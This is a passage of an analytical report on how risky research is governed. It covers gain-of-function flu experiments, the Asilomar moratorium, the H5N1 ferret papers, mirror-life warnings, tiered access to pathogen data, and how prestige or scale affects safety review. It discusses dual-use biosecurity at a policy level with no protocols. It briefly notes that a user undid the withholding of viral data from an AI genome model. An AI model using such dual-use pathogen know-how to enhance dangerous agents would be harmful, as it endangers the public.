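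A committee could instead refuse anything above a fixed level of risk. Casagrande favoured such a limit for each level of laboratory containment, whatever the researchers planned to do and whether the virus was an altered one or a more dangerous natural one. The physicist Adrian Kent made a related argument about particle colliders, deriving the acceptable risk from an acceptable number of expected deaths. A limit on risk would also need to cover the whole field, because a hundred laboratories each running a one-in-a-million risk would together run a risk of about one in ten thousand.

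A ceiling on risk takes no account of benefits. It could stop an experiment that might save a million lives because the risk was slightly too high, and allow a pointless one just below the limit. Defenders of a ceiling can answer that a committee should still weigh benefits below it and refuse the pointless experiment. They can also say that people who never agreed to a risk are entitled to some limit on it, however useful the research might be to others. The US ban on federal money for DGOF research already works this way, although its limit is in words, not numbers. The argument about consent is less persuasive in an emergency, when the people at risk from the experiment may also be the ones who would die without it.

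If an experiment could do catastrophic and irreversible harm, the precautionary approach shifts the burden of proof to the researchers, who must show that it is safe enough before they begin. Uncertainty counts against them. Lipsitch and Inglesby took a moderate version of this view. They wanted the flu experiments to stop until someone had properly assessed the risks, but not necessarily for good.

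But refusing research can also be dangerous. Fouchier observed that natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years over the previous century, and argued that the next one was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. If his research could help prevent it, stopping the work might lead to more deaths than continuing. A strict precautionary rule would then forbid both stopping and continuing. The best reply is that stopping would remove only one way of studying flu. Lipsitch and Inglesby counted more than 250 active NIH projects with flu or one of these coronaviruses in the title, and the funding pause affected 18. A broader definition of dangerous research would weaken this reply.

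Finally, reviewers can ask whether a safer experiment would answer the same question. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, based this test on the Nuremberg Code. In their reading, an experiment that endangers human life must have benefits that make up for the risk and that safer methods couldn't provide. A committee can apply the second condition without knowing the absolute risk, because it only needs to know which of two experiments is safer. That is often obvious. A computer simulation of a virus, for example, can't infect anyone. In the horsepox case, reviewers applying this test would have favored using the CDC's sample.

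A safer experiment may answer a slightly different question. Some supporters of the ferret research said its most valuable result was proof that a few mutations were enough for H5N1 to spread between mammals, which nobody could have proved for certain without making such a virus. In *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) defended their view that there were safer and better ways to study how flu spreads and to control it. Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no sign that the results had changed anyone's preparations, and some countries were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the experiments.

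An applicant can make almost any experiment look irreplaceable by describing its aim narrowly enough, so the committee should ask what anyone would do differently once they knew the result. In 2014, there was only a weak case that the ferret studies would change what anyone did. Researchers who needed a sick animal to test a coronavirus drug had a much stronger case.

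## Pausing research and withholding findings

A committee can refuse one proposal, but other laboratories may go ahead with the same kind of work. Scientists or governments have sometimes paused all work on a new line of research while they worked out how dangerous it was. Once an experiment is over, they can only try to control who learns the results. Biologists have tried both, and pauses have worked better than secrecy.

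### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to combine bacterial genes with a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object. Biologists did much of their work with *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that it might carry tumour genes into people. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had not meant to put the combined DNA into bacteria, but he postponed the experiment because he couldn't be sure his staff would be safe.

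Laboratory habits at the time gave him reason to worry. Fredrickson, who directed NIH during the dispute that followed, recalled in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs, and that some sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection.

By 1974 several groups were planning to copy genes from viruses and animals inside bacteria. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a letter to *Science*, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They asked scientists only to "carefully weigh" a third type, joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, and asked for no limits on other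 work in the field.

The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped to develop the technique, so they were giving up experiments of their own. They admitted that the risk was potential, not demonstrated. The pause was to last until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to stop the new molecules from spreading. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave researchers a rough idea of how long the pause would last.

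The National Library of Medicine and Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, both report that many scientists protested the moratorium but everyone observed it. Berg was not neutral, and since nobody inspected the laboratories, a small breach could have gone unnoticed.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers had mostly invited people who were doing or considering the research, along with experts on its hazards. The participants argued over a draft statement and voted on it by a show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories took suitable precautions.

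The final *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. Biologists at the meeting saw how to breed bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which helped with containment. The few experiments that stayed off limits involved DNA from highly dangerous microbes, genes for toxins, or more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful. The ten-litre limit is an early example of a rule based on size. The scientists assumed that the same experiment was riskier on a larger scale.

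NIH turned these ideas into its 1976 guidelines. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law on the subject. NIH paid for most of the research, so it could enforce its rules by withholding money. It could also amend them as scientists learned more.

Berg wrote that hundreds of millions of experiments over the next thirty years had caused no documented harm to public health. The moratorium therefore probably prevented no disaster. But nobody could have known in 1974 whether the experiments were dangerous, and the moratorium delayed a limited set of them by only about seven months before the conference.

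### What Asilomar left out

The scientists' agreement did not settle the public dispute over whether the research should go on. Fredrickson described about five years of angry hearings, draft bills and lawsuits. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Twenty-one journalists did attend the meeting, and Berg thought their presence had helped to win the public's trust. But it didn't give the public a say in the decision, and most of the people who made that decision wanted to do the experiments.

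According to *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the organisers of the Asilomar conference kept biosecurity and ethics off the agenda, nobody came from the developing world, and the participants did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, such as crops, which later caused a worldwide dispute. In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy suggests that Asilomar may have made it harder for scientists to take such public concerns seriously.

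Berg replied that most of these problems were still far off in 1975, and that the urgent question was whether the planned experiments would make anyone ill. That is a fair defence of leaving out gene therapy, which was many years away, but it is less convincing for biological weapons. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, people at the time thought the new Biological Weapons Convention had largely dealt with them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly broke it on an enormous scale.

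Still, the narrow agenda probably made agreement possible. Berg doubted that a similar conference could settle disputes over embryonic stem cells or genetically modified food, because people disagree about the values involved as well as the risks. If the organisers had invited everyone with a stake in genetic engineering, the discussion might have been fairer, but they might not have reached a decision in three days.

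### The ferret flu papers

By 2011, two teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, one led by Ron Fouchier and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. NIH had helped pay for both projects, and both had biosafety approval. But national reviewers considered the danger of misuse only in the autumn of 2011, when the experiments were over. By then, Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka had submitted his to *Nature*. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in Malta that September.

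The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to read the manuscripts. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had never advised against publishing a paper in full. It had no power over either journal, but both were willing to delay publication.

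In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They still believed in the research, but wanted time to explain its benefits and to let governments discuss it.

Meanwhile, officials looked for a way to follow the board's advice. Health authorities in countries with H5N1 outbreaks had good reason to see the missing details, so somebody would have to decide who could read the full papers and how to keep them from everyone else. No system for doing this existed, and American export and freedom-of-information laws made it hard to create one quickly. At a WHO meeting in February, a group of mostly flu experts favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

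The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further changes. Its members now thought the papers would not immediately enable anyone to do harm. They had also heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and they worried that secrecy would damage international cooperation on flu. Fouchier's revised paper also made clear that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports had suggested.

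Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained to NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce this result. The new evidence may have justified the change on its own. But by then the board's compromise had proved unworkable, and in practice its members had to choose between full publication and none. A member who still thought the details were dangerous might reasonably have voted to publish.

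*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him an export licence for it. Reviewers could have asked for safer experiments if they had seen the proposals before the work began, but by the end of 2011 they could only recommend cuts to papers whose main finding was already public.

The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. In January 2013 the researchers announced that they would resume work in countries that had settled their rules, which the United States had not yet done. The researchers had declared the pause themselves, and they also decided when to end it, although many of their critics thought the danger was as great as before.

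### Sharing data with some people

Scientists had trouble keeping secrets by agreement long before the flu papers. Time's *DOOMSDAY* compared the 1974 moratorium with 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. A French team led by Frédéric Joliot published its results anyway. This was a clear case of the unilateralist's curse, because the physicists could keep the secret only if everyone agreed.

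Graded access is an alternative to sharing findings with everyone or no one. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for new data on viruses, because scientists can use such data to train AI models that predict or design biological sequences. The paper sorts data into five levels by how much each type might help a model design a more dangerous virus.

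| Level | Data, roughly | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open to everyone |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with a record of who uses the data |
| 2 | How viruses that might cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive outdoors or escape detection | Users with a confirmed identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and drugs | Approved uses, in a secure computing system |
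| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are worse than the natural ones | Screened users, under the strictest controls |

At the top two levels, researchers would send their programs to the data instead of downloading it, and someone would check the results before they left the system. OpenSAFELY already does this with medical records from England. The proposal would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because fast sharing could then save many lives.

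An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would cover private laboratories as well as those with government money. Researchers would get a decision by a guaranteed date and could appeal it, unlike applicants under the 2026 American policy. However, researchers would make the first classification themselves, a weakness the proposal shares with that policy.

There is some evidence that the data matter. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals and plants, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. But according to Rice University, a user had released a version that undid this precaution within a month. The case suggests that leaving data out of one model does little good if anyone can download the same data elsewhere. That is also a problem for the proposal, which covers only new data and not what is already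 public. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that restricting the more detailed measurements will achieve less than they hope if models can learn enough from ordinary genetic sequences.

Graded access would have been only a partial answer to the ferret flu papers. It works best for datasets too large to use without a computer, but an approved reader could remember a short list of mutations and tell a colleague. No system of access can conceal that an experiment worked once its author has announced it.

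For now, the United States mostly leaves publication decisions to researchers and journals. The U.S. Government suggests that editors consider a stricter review for papers on potential DGOF research, but does not require it.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route. It asked scientists who already had money for such work, from any source, to stop voluntarily. Scientists could still study natural viruses if they did not expect the work to make the viruses more dangerous.

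Agencies could exempt a project if it was urgently necessary for public health or national security. NIH identified 21 affected projects and eventually let 10 continue. Some of these involved developing animals for testing MERS treatments. Ordinary mice don't catch the disease, so scientists may need to adapt the virus to mice, which makes it more harmful to a mammal. The definition covered useful work as well as the experiments that worried people, so the pause would have been much harder to defend without exemptions.

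The pause was to last until the government had completed a broad review and adopted a new policy, which took more than three years. NIH lifted it in December 2017, on the day HHS introduced its framework for reviewing enhanced pathogens. The pause ended with a procedure for judging each project, although Gryphon's assessment had not settled how dangerous the research was. The suspension that began in 2025 is due to end in much the same way.

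The funding pause was easier to enforce than the 1974 moratorium, because a university could hardly ignore the loss of a grant. But it covered fewer people, since companies and foreign governments could continue with their own money, whereas Berg and his colleagues had asked everyone to stop.

### Mirror organisms

Many of life's molecules could exist in left-handed and right-handed versions, like a pair of gloves, but living things nearly always use only one version of each. Chemists have made small mirror-image molecules and some large ones, and a few biologists hoped eventually to build a whole bacterium from such molecules.

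In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned against making mirror bacteria in the *Science* paper *Confronting risks of mirror life*. Immune systems often recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The group thought nobody could make such an organism for at least a decade. They said scientists should not try, and funders should not pay for the work, unless compelling new evidence showed it would be safe. Adamala and some of her co-authors had previously been interested in making mirror cells themselves.

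Critics doubted that a mirror bacterium would thrive in a world where much of the food has the wrong handedness. They also worried that a ban on a distant possibility would spread to useful research. The body breaks down mirror-image molecules slowly, which could make them good drugs. Ting Zhu, whose group at Westlake University in China makes large mirror-image molecules, has defended continued work on them. The scientists who issued the warning also wanted to protect this work, so the dispute is over where research should stop. A mirror ribosome, for example, could help manufacture drugs, but it would also be an important step towards a living mirror cell.

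In February 2025, scientists held a summit to mark fifty years since Asilomar. *spineless again*, a post by Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against risky virus research, reported that attendees generally agreed on a red line around mirror life. The group thought this was easier than agreeing about flu because leading researchers had already published a warning and NIH's leaders had not taken a position. Another likely reason is that hardly anyone's career depended on making mirror bacteria, while many virologists had spent years on flu. A conference on the risks followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June, and by December the US National Academies were reviewing the subject, according to Gillum and colleagues.

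In July 2026 the warning became part of the U.S. Government's ban on funding DGOF research. The creation of mirror organisms appears in a footnote to the first of the ban's seven outcomes, which concerns making an agent more harmful. The footnote was probably necessary because a mirror bacterium would be a new organism, not a more harmful version of an existing one.

The policy does not specify how far research towards a mirror organism may go. A project to make one mirror protein clearly isn't an attempt to create an organism, but a project to make a mirror ribosome is harder to classify, and the policy has no rule for it.

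### What makes a pause hold

These pauses suggest three conditions for success, but there are too few cases to prove much, and people may have forgotten other pauses that failed.

A pause is more likely to hold when only a few people can do the work. In 1974 few laboratories had the skills for recombinant DNA research, and most of the American ones relied on NIH funding. The 39 researchers who paused their work in 2012 included the leaders of both ferret projects. Few groups today could attempt to make a mirror cell, but that may change as the techniques improve. A moratorium among virologists with government grants would not have bound the company that paid for the horsepox synthesis.

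The people who could do the work must also believe that it is dangerous enough to justify waiting. The scientists behind the 1974 and 2024 appeals were worried about experiments that they or their colleagues might do. The flu researchers mostly thought their work was safe enough, and paused because others disagreed. Their voluntary pause lasted a year, but in 2014 the government had to use its control of funding. Grant conditions can make up for some disagreement if the researchers who disagree need the grants.

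Finally, scientists are more likely to accept a pause if they know what will end it. Berg's group promised a meeting within months. The 2014 pause was to end when officials finished a policy, but the affected researchers could do little to hurry them. The condition for making mirror bacteria is much harder to meet, because the most direct way to find out whether one is safe would be to make it. Experiments on mirror molecules might answer some of the questions without that risk. The US policy must be reviewed at least every four years, but the pause on mirror organisms may in practice be permanent unless such evidence appears.

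## Why a costly or prestigious project might receive less scrutiny

Pauses are rare, so most risky projects depend on ordinary review. Reviewers may be less likely to change or stop a large or prestigious project than a smaller or less prestigious one that poses the same risk.

Risk here must mean the risk that remains after a project's safeguards are in place. Suppose two laboratories plan the same experiment with the same virus, one with two assistants and a small grant, the other inside a $300 million programme. If the programme has better ventilation and its own safety officers, its risk is lower, and a committee may be right to ask it for fewer changes. The claim that cost or prestige reduces scrutiny is true only if the committee is more lenient than the difference in risk justifies.

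There are five main reasons to expect this, and each could be true without the others:

- most people qualified to review the project work in its field, or for the project itself;
- money already spent and promises already made raise the cost of stopping;
- reviewers defer to eminent people;
- a government body may judge its own project;
- rivalry between countries or companies makes delay look dangerous.

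Deference is a matter of prestige. The other four apply mainly to large projects.

### Reviewers with a stake in the project

A university can usually find someone with no stake in a small project to review it. Finding such a reviewer gets harder as a project grows, because the project employs more of the people who understand the subject. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* describes an extreme case at CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN said that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research, and all five members of its collider safety group worked in its theory division.

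The best figures on reviewers' conflicts of interest come from medicine. *Financial relationships between institutional review board members and industry* (2006) surveyed a random sample of 893 IRB members at 100 academic institutions, and about two thirds replied. Of those who replied, 36 per cent had had some tie to industry in the previous year, such as consulting or paid speaking. Most of these ties may never have mattered, but 78 members said that their board had considered a study sponsored by a company they had a tie with, or by one of its competitors. Of these 78, 23 per cent never disclosed the tie to an IRB official. Of the 62 who could vote, 22 said they voted on such studies at least some of the time.

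In the same survey, 85.5 per cent of IRB members said they had never thought that a colleague's industry ties improperly affected a decision. They may have been right, or they may not have known about the ties. The Harvard Gazette (2009) reported later research finding that many IRBs did not require members to disclose such ties.

A conflict of interest can work against the applicant, since a consultant to a rival company might want a study delayed. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration* examined votes by a committee that advises the agency on drugs for digestive diseases. Members with a conflict, all of whom had official permission to vote, cast 74 of the 476 votes. Of these conflicts, 41 were with competitors and 33 with the drug's sponsor. The share of votes with a conflict fell from 32 per cent in 1996–2000 to 10 per cent in 2016–2020, so even a specialised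 committee can reduce the problem.

A university that reviews its own project may have a conflict of interest even when industry isn't involved. Klitzman (2011), in *Members of the Same Club*, interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of American IRBs. Members might want to help an investigator or might be competing with her, and they could gain indirectly if a study benefited their colleagues or institution. They often decided for themselves whether to withdraw from a review.

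Indirect gain is the best reason to expect conflicts of interest to increase with a project's size, because a $50 million grant matters much more to a university than a $50,000 one. This is an inference, since the figures show only that conflicts are common among reviewers. They don't show whether large projects have more conflicts or whether conflicts lead to more approvals.

### Money already spent

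Suppose a research centre will cost $10 billion to build, produce results worth $8 billion, and carry an expected harm equivalent to $1 billion. A reviewer who sees the plan before construction starts should refuse it, because it would leave society $3 billion worse off. If the review takes place after the builders have spent $9 billion, the reviewer should let the project go ahead, because finishing it would cost only $1 billion more and bring a net gain of $6 billion. Stopping would still look like a mistake even if the expected harm were $6 billion.

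Everyone in this example reasons soundly, but real people also tend to treat money already spent as a reason to continue. *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure* (2013) attributes this to loss aversion, since stopping makes the loss certain while the project may still succeed if they continue. Time spent on the decision adds to their commitment in the same way.

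Promoters can take advantage of this. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) quotes Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, as an unusually candid insider. "If people knew the real cost from the start, nothing would ever be approved," Brown wrote about a transport terminal that was $300 million over budget. He advised starting to dig a hole so big that the city would have to find the money to fill it.

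Flyvbjerg studies megaprojects, which typically cost $1 billion or more, and reports that nine out of ten go over budget. He estimates that only about one in a thousand meets its targets for cost, time and benefits. He gets this figure by multiplying three one-in-ten chances, which assumes they are independent. But he also points out that delays raise costs, so projects that finish on time are probably more likely to stay within budget. The true success rate may therefore be well above one in a thousand, though still low.

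*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compared forecasts with results for 2,062 public projects in 104 countries. Costs exceeded estimates by an average of 24 per cent for roads, 40 per cent for rail and 85 per cent for dams. Rail projects attracted about a third fewer passengers than forecast, although forecasts of benefits for roads, bridges and power plants were fairly accurate on average. Depending on the type of project, planners had overstated the ratio of benefits to costs by roughly 50 to 200 per cent. The forecasts had not improved over time.

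These findings are about budgets, and a dam can cost twice its estimate and still be safe. Averages for roads and dams also do not show whether reviewers were more lenient with bigger projects. The data cover only projects that somebody decided to build, so they leave out large projects that reviewers stopped.

The warning about forecasts carries over to safety review, because a committee that weighs a project's risks against its promised benefits may be relying on overestimates of those benefits. This can happen even when promoters are honest. Flyvbjerg and Bester note that if governments build only the projects that look good on paper, they will tend to choose those with overestimated benefits and underestimated costs, even when the estimates are accurate on average. Similarly, a committee that approves the experiments with the lowest estimated risk will tend to pick those with underestimated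 risks.

### Deference to famous people

The clearest evidence that reviewers defer to eminent researchers comes from an experiment at a journal, described in *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022). The experiment used a finance paper by two authors at the same American university. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations. Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. The journal's editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper and received 534 reports. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some neither.

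The main comparison used 313 reports from people whose invitations named no author, so that Smith's fame could not affect who agreed to take part.

| Name on the paper | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 24.8% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 18.6% | 58.8% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the same text higher marks for novelty and for how well the data supported its conclusions. They couldn't have been trying to please him, because their reports were anonymous. Huber and colleagues think the reviewers knew of Smith's earlier work and assumed this paper was good too.

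The effect is large, but the experiment used only one paper and one pair of authors. Some reviewers may also have reacted to what they guessed about Inoua's nationality rather than to his obscurity. Such guesses wouldn't explain why reviewers judged the paper so much more favorably with Smith's name than with no name.

Other experiments have found less bias. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied the authors' countries and universities. They found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings. A respected university is a much weaker sign of status than a Nobel prize, which may explain part of the difference in results. *The present and future of peer review* cites a computing conference where reviewers who could see names and affiliations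 favoured famous authors, top universities and top companies, but stresses that such biases depend heavily on context.

Deference to prestige could be weaker or stronger in safety review than in the experiment. It could be weaker because a Nobel prize is some evidence that a researcher writes good papers but poor evidence that she follows safety rules, such as locking freezers. A biosafety committee can also check whether she follows them. Deference could be stronger because committee members often work at her institution and may need her goodwill, whereas the journal's reviewers were anonymous to the author.

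### The Macchiarini case

In 2010 the Karolinska Institute, the Swedish medical university whose professors choose the Nobel laureates in medicine, recruited Paolo Macchiarini, a surgeon famous for transplanting windpipes. He also worked at the Karolinska University Hospital, where in 2011 and 2012 he gave synthetic windpipes to three patients, all of whom later died.

In 2014 four doctors at the hospital complained to the institute that Macchiarini's papers made the results look better than they were. The institute asked an outside surgeon, Bengt Gerdin, to investigate, and he concluded in 2015 that Macchiarini had committed misconduct. The vice-chancellor, Anders Hamsten, set Gerdin's investigation aside that August, according to the research-integrity blog For Better Science (2016).

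Swedish Television broadcast a three-part documentary in January 2016. On 4 February the university's board ordered an external inquiry, which produced Heckscher, Carlberg and Gahmberg's *Karolinska Institutet and the Macchiarini case* (2016). Separate investigators examined the hospital's role.

In Karolinska University Hospital's *The Macchiarini case* (2016), the hospital's investigators found that the hospital had recruited Macchiarini despite warning signs, that the scientific basis for his transplants was inadequate, and that the operations should have gone through ethical review. Doctors have more freedom to try an unproven treatment when a patient is about to die, but the investigators concluded that these patients' condition was not immediately life-threatening. The Local's *Report details Karolinska errors in Macchiarini case* (2016) adds that the Karolinska Institute had pressed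 the hospital to hire him.

It was also unclear who was supposed to supervise him. He held his post at an ear, nose and throat clinic but mostly operated at a chest clinic about 25 kilometres away. The hospital's investigators, quoted in For Better Science, thought this had let him move between the two "too freely".

Heckscher's team found that Karolinska Institutet had improperly pushed through Macchiarini's recruitment in 2010 and the extension of his contract in 2013, according to the institute's press release *The Macchiarini case*. The team also criticised how the institute had handled the misconduct allegations. Karin Dahlman-Wright, then the acting vice-chancellor, blamed "a long chain of poor and absent decisions" (Karolinska Institutet, 2016). In 2017 a national panel found misconduct in six of Macchiarini's papers, and in 2023 a Swedish appeal court convicted him of gross assault.

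Macchiarini's prestige probably helped him. The institute wanted him enough to press the hospital to hire him, and its head overruled the investigator who found against him. But the institute's departing chairman, Lars Leijonborg, described a wider problem, "a culture where it is acceptable to occasionally ignore laws, rules, ethics and morals". If the institute was equally careless about obscure surgeons, Macchiarini's fame was not the cause. Settling this would require comparing his treatment with that of others who tried unproven operations there at the time.

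The case also differs from the journal experiment because the operations never went to an ethics committee that could have deferred to him. If prestige protected him, it did so mostly through the managers who hired him and failed to send his work for review. Making IRBs more independent would not have solved that. The case also offers little evidence about scale, since it involved one surgeon and three patients.

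### Agencies that judge their own projects

Government regulators usually guard against careless companies, but sometimes the government itself runs the dangerous project. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, argues that American agencies often decide for themselves whether their own experiments are safe enough. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration frequently take action against private parties over a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but Johnson found no comparable outside check on federal laboratories that might endanger millions.

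He argues that people take too much risk when they get the benefit and others share the danger, even if they are in danger themselves. He doesn't think agency staff are unusually reckless. He illustrates the argument with Mike Mullane, an astronaut who stayed on the space shuttle's upper deck during re-entry to see the view, although his job in an emergency was to open the escape hatch on the deck below. Mullane accepted a slightly higher risk of death for himself and imposed it on his four crewmates.

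An agency's concern for its own survival can also weaken its scrutiny of a project. Johnson cites the investigators of the 2003 loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, who found that NASA's wish to avoid delays had compromised safety. NASA feared that delays would help politicians who wanted to end the programme. Staff understood that raising a safety problem might harm their careers, while a manager who ignored one would probably have moved on before anything went wrong.

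Courts rarely correct this. People can sue the federal government for injuries, but the law offers only compensation afterwards and exempts decisions that involve policy judgment. Judges have read the exemption broadly. In one case, a government employee winched the door of a bomb-damaged car during a training exercise while a police technician was leaning inside, and the car struck her head. The court held that the decision to use the winch was exempt. Environmental law requires agencies to study the effects of major projects, but an agency that has studied a danger properly may still go ahead.

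In a later article, *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, Johnson proposes that judges who can't settle the science should examine the people who assessed the risk. They could ask whether the assessors were independent, whether their institution put pressure on them, and how far their conclusions depended on untested assumptions. These questions would also help when nearly every expert works for the project.

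Johnson's examples show that judging one's own project can go wrong, but not how often it does, or whether it goes wrong more often for large government projects than for small ones. Companies have the same incentives as governments. His argument supports the claim about scale only if governments are more likely to judge their largest projects themselves and leave smaller ones to outside reviewers. That is plausible for projects too expensive for anyone else to build. But under the 2017 framework, NIH decided whether anyone else would review the virus experiments it wanted to fund, and those were small by comparison.

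### Rivals who might get there first

If a foreign laboratory will do an experiment anyway, a long review at home may seem to give up the discovery without preventing the danger. This argument holds only if the rival won't wait, which reviewers can seldom know. Both sides may also make the same argument, each citing the other as the reason to hurry.

There is little direct evidence for this premise. *Columbia* is a case where fear of delay made a project less safe, but NASA feared critics at home, not a competitor abroad. The 2026 American policy allows faster reviews of work critical to national security, but the board that would do them is not yet running, so nobody can tell whether the faster reviews will be more lenient.

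A rival can also increase scrutiny, because it gains from pointing out a project's dangers. The IRB members who competed with the investigators they reviewed had a similar motive. Rivalry weakens review only if the people who decide care more about losing the race than about what their competitors say.

### Why size might bring more scrutiny

Large projects are hard to hide because journalists write about them, legislators vote on their budgets, and neighbours notice the building work. This publicity matters only if somebody who objects can change the project, so it is more useful when a project takes ten years to build than when a surgeon can finish in a day. In the Macchiarini case, the institute's board ordered its inquiry within weeks of the documentary, but the operations had taken place more than three years earlier.

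A large project also has more staff who might speak up. Suppose a plan contains a serious hazard and each employee has an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing and reporting it. With 50 employees, there is about a 39 per cent chance that at least one will report it. With 500, the chance is over 99 per cent. But if the larger organisation makes its staff more reluctant to speak, so that each has only a 0.1 per cent chance, the overall chance falls back to about 39 per cent.

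Some organisations discourage dissent. Samuel Goudsmit, who ran the physics department at Brookhaven, an American government laboratory, wrote in 1957 that he would refuse use of the laboratory's accelerator to anyone whose "emotional build-up might be detrimental to the cooperative spirit", however good a physicist they were. Johnson thinks physicists in such a place could expect to damage their careers by taking a disaster scenario at all seriously.

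Finally, a rich project can pay for safety officers, engineers and outside checks that a small laboratory can't afford. These lower the risk if they work, although four engineering reviews of magnets for CERN's collider missed a simple flaw that later made a magnet explode. The project's own safety staff may also find it hard to recommend stopping it. They are probably most useful for finding faults that its managers would be glad to fix.

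### Why famous failures are a biased sample

Most people who believe the claim have a notorious case in mind, such as Macchiarini's, but prestigious failures are more likely to become notorious. Suppose there are 1,000 obscure projects and 100 prestigious ones, and review fails badly in 5 per cent of each, which is 50 obscure projects and five prestigious ones. If journalists find out about 4 per cent of the obscure failures and 80 per cent of the prestigious ones, the public will hear of two obscure cases and four prestigious ones. Anyone who divides the reported cases by the number of projects will think that review fails 20 times as often for prestigious projects, although the true rates are identical.

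Successful reviews are also harder to notice. If a committee persuades a famous scientist to use a safer virus, there is no accident to report. If it talks her out of the experiment, there may be no public record that she proposed it.

Collections of cases can also mislead in the other direction. In the 1960s the economist Albert Hirschman suggested that planners who underestimate a project's difficulties also underestimate their own ability to overcome them, so ignorance does some good by getting projects started. His idea was popular at the World Bank, but he had studied only 11 projects, and Flyvbjerg reports that Hirschman privately admitted biasing his analysis "to emphasize unexpected successes". Flyvbjerg and Bester's much larger sample did not support his theory, though it has gaps because the managers of badly run projects often don't release the figures.

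Researchers could test safety review with an experiment like the one with Smith's paper. They could write a proposal with a known flaw, such as an unnecessarily dangerous strain, and send it to many biosafety committees that had agreed to take part. Some copies would name a Nobel laureate and others an unknown scientist. Independently of the name, some would describe a $200,000 project and others part of a $200 million programme, with the same experiment and safeguards. The researchers could then compare how many committees in each group demanded a safer strain or refused approval, which would separate the effect of prestige from that of scale.

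## The first atomic test, particle colliders and plutonium-powered spacecraft

People have asked whether a few government projects might kill thousands of people, or everyone. In the four cases below, people who worked for the project or shared its aims did most of the safety review. The feared disasters did not happen, but that doesn't prove the reviews were good, because even a careless reviewer will be right to approve a project if the danger is imaginary.

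### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

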